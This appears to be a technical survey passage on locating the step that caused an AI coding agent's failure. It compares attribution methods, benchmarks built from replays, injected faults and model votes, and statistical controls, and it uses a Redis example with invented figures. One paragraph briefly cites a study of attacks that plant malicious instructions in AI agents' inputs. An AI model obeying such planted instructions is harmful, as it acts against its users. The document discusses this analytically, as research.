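where $d_t$ is the difficulty of the task, $x_i$ is a feature of the run, such as how many tests the agent executed, and *b* is the weight of that feature. If exactly one of runs *i* and *j* failed, the probability that it was *i* is

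$$\frac{e^{b x_i}}{e^{b x_i}+e^{b x_j}}.$$

The difficulty cancels, so the investigator doesn't have to measure it. If *b* = −0.5 and the agent executed four tests in one run and one in the other, there is a 0.18 probability that the run with four tests is the one that failed.

However, only factors that stay the same across the runs cancel. An agent that misunderstands the task may run fewer tests and also write the wrong code, which would make *b* negative even if extra tests had no effect.

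Shi and Assunção included the model's failure rate as a second feature and found that their predictors still added nothing measurable. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a conditional logit directly on runs of the same task, but after five steps it reached only 0.547.

These weak results need not conflict with the resampling experiments in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, in which the chance of passing often fell sharply early in the run. Those drops came from the agent's beliefs about a particular piece of code, such as which Matplotlib class handles spacing. The researchers tested their predictors on tasks absent from the training data, where such beliefs would be new. An investigator who studies one task can instead look for mistakes specific to it.

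### Spectrum-based attribution

*Spectrum-based fault localization* is an established way to debug ordinary programs. The programmer records which parts of the code each test executes and suspects the parts that run mostly in failing tests. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, apply this idea to the actions of agents. Their method is FAMAS, which was less accurate than TrajAudit on the coding runs in RootSE. It works as follows:

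1. Run the failed task another 20 times from the start.
2. Have a language model convert each log into a list of actions, recording which agent took each action and what state resulted, and group the actions that mean the same thing.
3. Count the failing and passing runs that contain each action, and rank the actions of the original run.

FAMAS therefore needs new runs, but no saved states and no corrections. Its score starts from an older formula called Kulczynski2:

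$$K=\frac12\left(\frac{f}{F}+\frac{f}{f+p}\right).$$

Here *F* is the number of failing runs, and *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing runs that contain the action. The first fraction is high if most failing runs contain the action, and the second is high if most runs with the action fail.

Suppose the Redis task has 21 runs, of which 14 fail and 7 pass. The false claim about the loader occurs in 12 failing runs and in one passing run, where the agent later corrected itself. The claim scores ½(12/14 + 12/13) = 0.89. Opening the loader's source code is harmless, but it scores almost as high, ½(14/14 + 14/21) = 0.83, because it happens in all 21 runs.

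The complete FAMAS score is

$$\alpha\,K_\lambda\,(1+\beta)(1+\gamma).$$

In $K_\lambda$, an action that occurs several times in a run counts slightly less, by a factor of λ = 0.9 for each repetition. β is the action's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs that contain the action. The factor α is 1 for an action that occurs once in the failed run, but according to the published formula,

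$$\alpha=1+\log_{1/\lambda} m$$

for one that occurs *m* times. With λ = 0.9, an action that occurs twice has α = 7.6, so repetition can easily outweigh the comparison between failing and passing runs.

On the 184 failures in Who&When, FAMAS's top-ranked action matched the experts' label 29.3% of the time. The best method that had GPT-4o read the log reached 19.7%, even with the correct answer to the task available. On the long logs of Magentic-One, FAMAS scored 41.4% and GPT-4o at most 8.8%. In one of these runs, the agents used an inaccurate search query at step 3 and a similar one at step 21. GPT-4o attributed the failure to a missing file at step 11, but the bad search recurred in failing repeats, while passing repeats used a better one.

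Analysing one failure took 105 minutes on average. With five repeats, FAMAS found 46 of the actions on average, compared with 54 with all 20. A correct answer names a kind of action, which may occur at several steps, so these figures make FAMAS look somewhat better than figures for naming an exact step would.

The method also works poorly when every repeat fails. The second fraction in *K* is then 1 for every action, so *K* ranks actions only by how often they recur, and reading the task would score as high as any mistake. This may be common. An alternative formula, Tarantula, found only 2.2% of the labelled actions, which Ge and colleagues attribute mainly to the fact that it requires successful runs. Some of FAMAS's accuracy may therefore come from identifying actions that agents often repeat, not from comparing failing and passing runs.

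### Causal discovery from logs

*Causal discovery* tries to infer from data which variables influence which others. If A affects C only through B, then A and C are correlated overall but not among cases with the same value of B. An algorithm can search for such patterns and draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind DoVer) applies this to agents' logs. Its algorithm describes each step by its technical complexity, its interactions with other agents, its timing and the consistency of its output. It also summarizes the task and the system's settings in a set of numbers called the context. It links steps that are still statistically related after accounting for the context, then determines the direction of each link. To score a step, it multiplies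 the estimated effects along each path from that step to the failure and combines the results. Another stage simulates a better version of each suspect step, and a separate module uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the agents.

With unlimited data, the algorithm recovers the correct graph if several assumptions hold:

- **Causal Markov condition.** Once the direct causes of a variable are known, the variable is independent of everything it doesn't influence.
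- **Faithfulness.** Influences never cancel exactly. (This has nothing to do with the faithfulness of a chain of thought.) If early editing left more time for tests but caused equally many extra mistakes, the data would show no relationship.
- **Contextual sufficiency.** The context captures every common cause of the variables.
- **Acyclicity.** No chain of influences returns to its starting point.

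Contextual sufficiency is hard to satisfy in a coding run. A false belief the model forms at step 3 can affect steps 4 and 5, but measurements of complexity and timing may not capture it. The model also usually sees all its earlier steps, so nearly every step could influence every later one, and an algorithm that looks for missing links will find few.

The paper also reverses the arrows of the data flow, a principle it calls "performance causal inversion", and states that the reversed arrows run from cause to effect. Its own example contradicts this, because if agent A sends bad data to agent B and B fails, both the data and the causal influence go from A to B. Reversed arrows don't represent causes, but they can help an investigator trace a failure backwards, and removing them lowered step accuracy by 8.1 percentage points.

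On Who&When, Ma and colleagues report that the method found the labelled step in 36.2% of the short, algorithmically generated failures and 18.2% of those from Magentic-One. They tested on a tenth of the dataset, about 18 failures, so both figures are uncertain. On coding runs from SWE-bench, the method's accuracy was 14.3%, while other methods averaged 10.5%.

They also had GPT-4o repair the suspect step in 50 failed runs and let the agents continue. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random modifications. This intervention is better evidence than the graph, although targeted advice could help even if the graph were wrong.

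### What repeated runs can and cannot settle

Repeated runs can measure the effect of the first step without any intervention. They all start in the same state, so the model's random choice of first action works like a randomized experiment. If 50 runs begin by searching for the error message and 50 by reading the tests, the difference between the two groups' pass rates estimates the effect of that choice.

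*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) provides data for such a comparison. In its benchmark, 22 models attempted each of 108 tool-use tasks three times, and 515 of the 2,286 model-task combinations included both successes and failures. In those 515, runs that began with a less common tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, so the choice of first tool made no detectable difference.

Later steps are harder to study because the runs have diverged by then. An agent that runs a test at step 30 and one that doesn't may already have different code and different chances of passing. Lee nevertheless concludes that departing from the usual tools over a whole run causes failure. He reasons that runs of the same model on the same task differ only because of random sampling. For each task, he identified the tools that most of the successful runs by other families of models had used. Successful runs kept closer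 to this set than failed runs of the same model on the same task, by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But random sampling also affects whether the agent misunderstands the task, and a misunderstanding could cause both unusual tool choices and failure. The difference in tools was undetectable halfway through the runs and clear only by the three-quarter point. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, but it would also appear if agents tried unusual tools because their runs were already going badly. Either explanation fits his finding that an unusual call was 22.7 percentage points more likely after another unusual call. To decide between them, an investigator would have to change the choice of tool and let the run continue.

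The Redis runs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent first writes its `validate` method in the wrong place in exactly the 13 runs that contain the false claim. The claim and the edit then both have *K* = 0.89, and a conditional logit can't separate them either, because no run contains one without the other. The records therefore can't show whether the claim led to the edit or only justified it. More runs help only if some contain just one of the two, and those runs may be unusual in other ways. Intervening just before the claim can produce such a run.

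## Checking an attribution before relying on it

The false claim at step 3 convincingly explains the Redis failure, but that explanation may still be wrong. An auditor can test the method on runs whose cause is already known, and can test this particular result with *controls*, extra replays that help rule out other explanations.

### Where known answers come from

| Source of the answer | Who decides it | Main weakness |
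|---|---|---|
| Human labels | People who read the transcript | They may choose a conspicuous mistake that had no effect |
| Labels voted by models | Several language models that read the transcript | They may all make the same mistake |
| Injected faults | Someone who damages one step of a passing run | The damage may be easier to spot than a natural mistake |
| Synthetic systems | The designer, who builds in the cause | They are much simpler than a coding agent |

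The human labels in Who&When depend on judgement, and the experts who made them were unsure about many. In a synthetic system like the ones Shah used, the correct attribution is known for certain, but matching it shows only that the calculation works. Many larger collections get their labels from injected faults or model votes.

### AgenTracer: labels from replays and injected faults

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, combined two methods to build a collection of labelled failures called TracerTraj. (This is not the group behind Who&When.) They ran multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general research tasks, then labelled the failed runs by replaying them:

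1. The model DeepSeek-R1 reads the run, the error messages and the correct solution. It proposes a small correction to the first step, with instructions not to give away the whole solution.
2. The system applies the correction and runs the rest again.
3. If the new run succeeds, that step becomes the label and the search stops. Otherwise the search moves to the next step.

For successful runs, DeepSeek-R1 damages one step and the system reruns the rest. If the run now fails, the damaged step becomes the label.

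TracerTraj has 2,476 labelled runs, 1,288 of them coding runs. The coding tasks come from MBPP+, KodCode and Blackjack, and are mostly short, self-contained exercises, unlike the repository tasks in SWE-bench.

The labels have a weakness. The procedure re-runs each corrected step only once, and the paper describes no untouched re-runs for comparison. Suppose a useless correction is followed by a lucky pass 10% of the time, and the decisive step is the tenth. The search then stops too early with probability

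$$1-0.9^9\approx 61\%.$$

The injected faults have the opposite problem, because a successful run may fail by chance when the system repeats its later steps.

Zhang and colleagues used these labels to train AgenTracer-8B, a small model based on Qwen3-8B. Half of its reward was for naming the right agent and half for naming the right step. An answer *d* steps away from the label earned $e^{-d^2/2}$ of the step reward, which is 0.61 for one step and 0.14 for two. The table shows how often each model named the exact step without seeing the correct solution.

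| Test runs | AgenTracer-8B | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| TracerTraj, coding | 18.9% | 14.2% (Qwen3-Coder) |
| TracerTraj, mathematics | 57.6% | 46.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| TracerTraj, general tasks | 35.6% | 29.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 37.3% | 38.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 20.7% | 19.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

Coding was the tracer's weakest area. It named the right agent in 72.2% of the coding runs but the right step in fewer than one in five. Its lead over Qwen3-Coder was only six or seven runs. (The paper lists 147 coding test runs, but many of the other models' percentages fit 127.) In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues claim a lead of up to 18.18% on Who&When over models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but the lead over Claude in naming the step was at most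 3.4 percentage points.

The researchers also gave the tracer's explanations to multi-agent systems that had failed a task and reported gains of 4.8% to 14.2%. As with FLKR's repairs, these gains don't show that the diagnosis was right.

### Whether injected faults resemble natural ones

AgenTracer damages a run using a prompt for concrete code changes, with examples that include making a function return nothing and adding the same item twice. The false claim in the Redis run is harder to notice because it looks reasonable until the reader compares it with the loader.

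Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested how easy injected faults are to spot. One benchmark they used was Who&When Pro, whose developers take a successful run and add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it err there. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately, so it can't compare a claim with earlier evidence. It still found the faulty step in 95.2% of the runs from the agent system smolagents. In a system that plays text games, it found all 311 faulty steps, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of them after reading the whole run.

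In 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the faulty step, which accidentally gave away the step's location. Small models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Judges without this training lost at most nine points. A tracer trained on injected faults may therefore learn to recognize signs of how the faults were injected. Xu and Gao did not examine TracerTraj, but its injected half carries the same risk.

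They also compared injected and natural failures in another benchmark, AFTraj:

| Method | Injected faults found | Natural faults found | All faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1, reading every turn so far | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie overall only because of the benchmark's mix of failures. The type of task may explain part of the difference, since every coding failure in the test was injected and most failures on general tasks were natural. When Xu and Gao looked only at the general tasks, the classifier's advantage on injected faults shrank from 45.7 to 12.5 points, and the remaining advantage could have been due to chance. Because the test included no natural coding failures, the results don't show how well either method handles them.

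Studies in neighbouring fields also suggest caution. *DataTrace* (2026) found that its injected faults shared no fault types with ten real incidents in data pipelines. The real faults were almost all logic errors that produced no error message. The models still ranked in the same order on both kinds. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) injected faults into the cloud software OpenStack. Faults written by a language model caused more visible crashes, while faults generated by fixed rules more often corrupted data silently, so the choice of injector affects which failures a tool has to diagnose.

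Keeping only the faults that change the verdict narrows the sample further. *VERSE* (2026) injected 3,868 single faults into solved runs, and 35.7% of them caused a failure. The rate ranged from 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop to 0.4% for cutting off part of the context. A benchmark that discards the harmless injections will contain mostly faults that agents rarely recover from. Some of these are also easy to locate. The attribution method in *VERSE* identified the exact step for 95.6% of corrupted tool arguments, but that is little evidence of how well it would find a mistaken belief.

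An auditor can make a more realistic test by planting a mistake the agent has made in another run. For example, the auditor could take a Redis run in which the agent understood the loader, replace its true statement about the loader with the false one from the other run, and keep the altered run if it now usually fails. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool for injecting faults into an existing workflow. The auditor should report scores on planted and natural failures separately.

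### ReCast: labels from three model judges

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to label 1,496 failed runs for training another attribution method. Each model read the whole transcript and named the step that caused the failure.

| Result of the vote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid answers agreed | 766 | 51.2% |
| Two of three agreed | 346 | 23.1% |
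| People reviewed the run and chose the label | 384 | 25.7% |

The runs came from general research and web tasks, not coding. Nobody replayed runs to label them, so about three-quarters of the labels are opinions shared by three models, and the rest are a human reader's judgement.

Jin and colleagues' trained method found the labelled step in 91.4% of test runs from Who&When Pro, but in only 45.4% and 33.3% of runs from the two human-labelled parts of Who&When. The injected faults in Who&When Pro may be easier to find, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the 91.4% comes from a version trained on other Who&When Pro runs. The coding runs in Who&When Pro also have only three steps each, so the 91.4% is a poor guide to the method's accuracy on a 70-step run.

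### Why agreement does not establish a cause

Several judges reading the same transcript can agree on the wrong step, because they see the same evidence and a conspicuous but harmless error can mislead all of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would seldom choose the same wrong step. Suppose each of three judges independently has a 70% chance of choosing such an error. All three then choose it in 34% of runs, and at least two choose it in 78%, so the majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge.

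In the Redis case, three judges might all choose the weak test at step 4. Their agreement would show that the test looks bad, but we still wouldn't know the pass rate after a better test, however many judges we added. In the resampling study of coding runs, the chance of success did not measurably fall after most of the steps that judges named.

Accurate labels can still lead to a false causal conclusion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied attacks on AI agents and labelled how each malicious instruction reached the agent. A language model that could see the labels agreed with all 50 it checked. Responses from online services delivered the instruction in 84.9% of the unsafe actions, but also in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the high share doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to that route. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the researchers found no clear difference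 between service responses and local files.

### Four controls for a replay

| Control | What the investigator does | What a similar pass rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched re-run | Continues from the same state with the original step | The corrected run passed by luck |
| Irrelevant correction | Sends a message of the same length and form about something else | Any interruption would have helped |
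| Same correction at an innocent step | Gives the agent the same information elsewhere | The information helps, but the suspect step isn't special |
| Fresh runs and related tasks | Turns the repair into a general instruction and starts new runs with and without it | The repair does not prevent the mistake in general |

The irrelevant correction has to be unrelated in content to the real one. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. A placebo, a failure message for a different call, reproduced most of the effect. But the two calls shared much of their text, so the placebo contained part of the treatment. In the Redis case, a message about another part of the loader could likewise prompt the agent to reread the code, so a message about the format of the log output would be a better placebo.

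If supplying a fact about the loader at step 1 also makes the run pass, as it probably would, step 3 may still have caused the failure. The auditor then needs other evidence, such as the drop in the pass rate at step 3.

Fresh runs test whether the diagnosis is useful. *BenchTrace* (2026) asked agents to reflect on a failure and then tested whether they avoided it in a related situation. Agents that detected the failure, located the step and explained it correctly did significantly better. Locating the step alone was associated with worse results, since it didn't tell the agent what to change. Testing on related tasks also guards against an instruction that just contains the solution to one task. The investigator should include tasks that the agent already solves, because a new instruction can make the agent do worse on them.

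### False alarms when testing many steps

At the usual 5% level, a test wrongly reports an effect for one harmless step in 20. If an investigator tests all 70 steps of a run and none of them had any effect, the expected number of false alarms is

$$70\times0.05=3.5.$$

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{70}$, or about 97%. An investigator who tests every step and reports the most striking result will therefore almost always find a significant one, even if no step affected the outcome.

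One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less, but it requires much stronger evidence. Suppose 20 continuations have a correction and 20 don't, and none of the uncorrected ones pass. The table shows how many corrected continuations must pass for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small groups.

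| Steps tested | Level for each test | Passes needed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 5 | 1% | 7 |
| 70 | 0.07% | 10 |

Testing only a shortlist of steps therefore requires less evidence as well as less computation. Another remedy is to use the first round only to find candidate steps, then retest those steps on new continuations. On average, a second test at the 5% level would flag only 0.175 of the 3.5 false alarms again. The investigator should fix the number of continuations beforehand, since adding more until the result looks significant also produces false alarms.

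### What an audit report should state

The auditor should state in the report what they compared, how often, and what could still be wrong. Under replay fidelity, they should state what kind of match they checked. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of four comparable answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. An auditor working with a hosted model may therefore have to compare how often each behaviour occurs instead of comparing exact text. The auditor should also compare the restored state with the original run, not just with other restored copies.

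Here is a report for the Redis case. All its figures are invented, and the intervals are approximate 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The false statement at step 3 contributed to the failure of the test that loads an invalid Redis setting |
| Definition of cause | A change in the chance of passing that test |
| Alternatives compared | The same model redraws step 3, or it receives the message "The loader validates only top-level sections" after step 3 |
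| Check of the verdict | The test passed 10 of 10 times with the reference patch and failed 10 of 10 times with the agent's patch |
| Number of re-runs | 40 in each group, fixed in advance; the auditor chose step 3 from the transcript before any replay |
| Result of redrawing step 3 | 22 of 40 passed, against 6 of 40 with the original step: 40 points (21 to 59) |
| Result of the correction | 36 of 40 passed, against the same 6 of 40: 75 points (61 to 89) |
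| Irrelevant correction | 7 of 40 passed |
| Same correction before step 1 | 35 of 40 passed |
| Fresh runs of the task | With the instruction "find the code that calls your new method", 34 of 40 passed, against 24 of 40 without it: 25 points (6 to 44) |
| Five related tasks | With the instruction, 61 of 100 runs passed, against 52 of 100 without it: 9 points (−5 to 23) |
| Replay fidelity | Files and messages matched the saved state in all 200 restorations; the agent repeated the false claim in 21 of 40 redraws |
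| Not tested | Redraws of the other four steps, other models, and requirements that the test does not cover |

The correction worked about as well before step 1 as after step 3, so its success does not show that step 3 was the deciding step. The evidence against step 3 comes from the redraws, in which nobody gave the agent the missing fact. Based on these figures, the auditor could recommend the new instruction for this task, but would need more runs to know whether it helps on other tasks.
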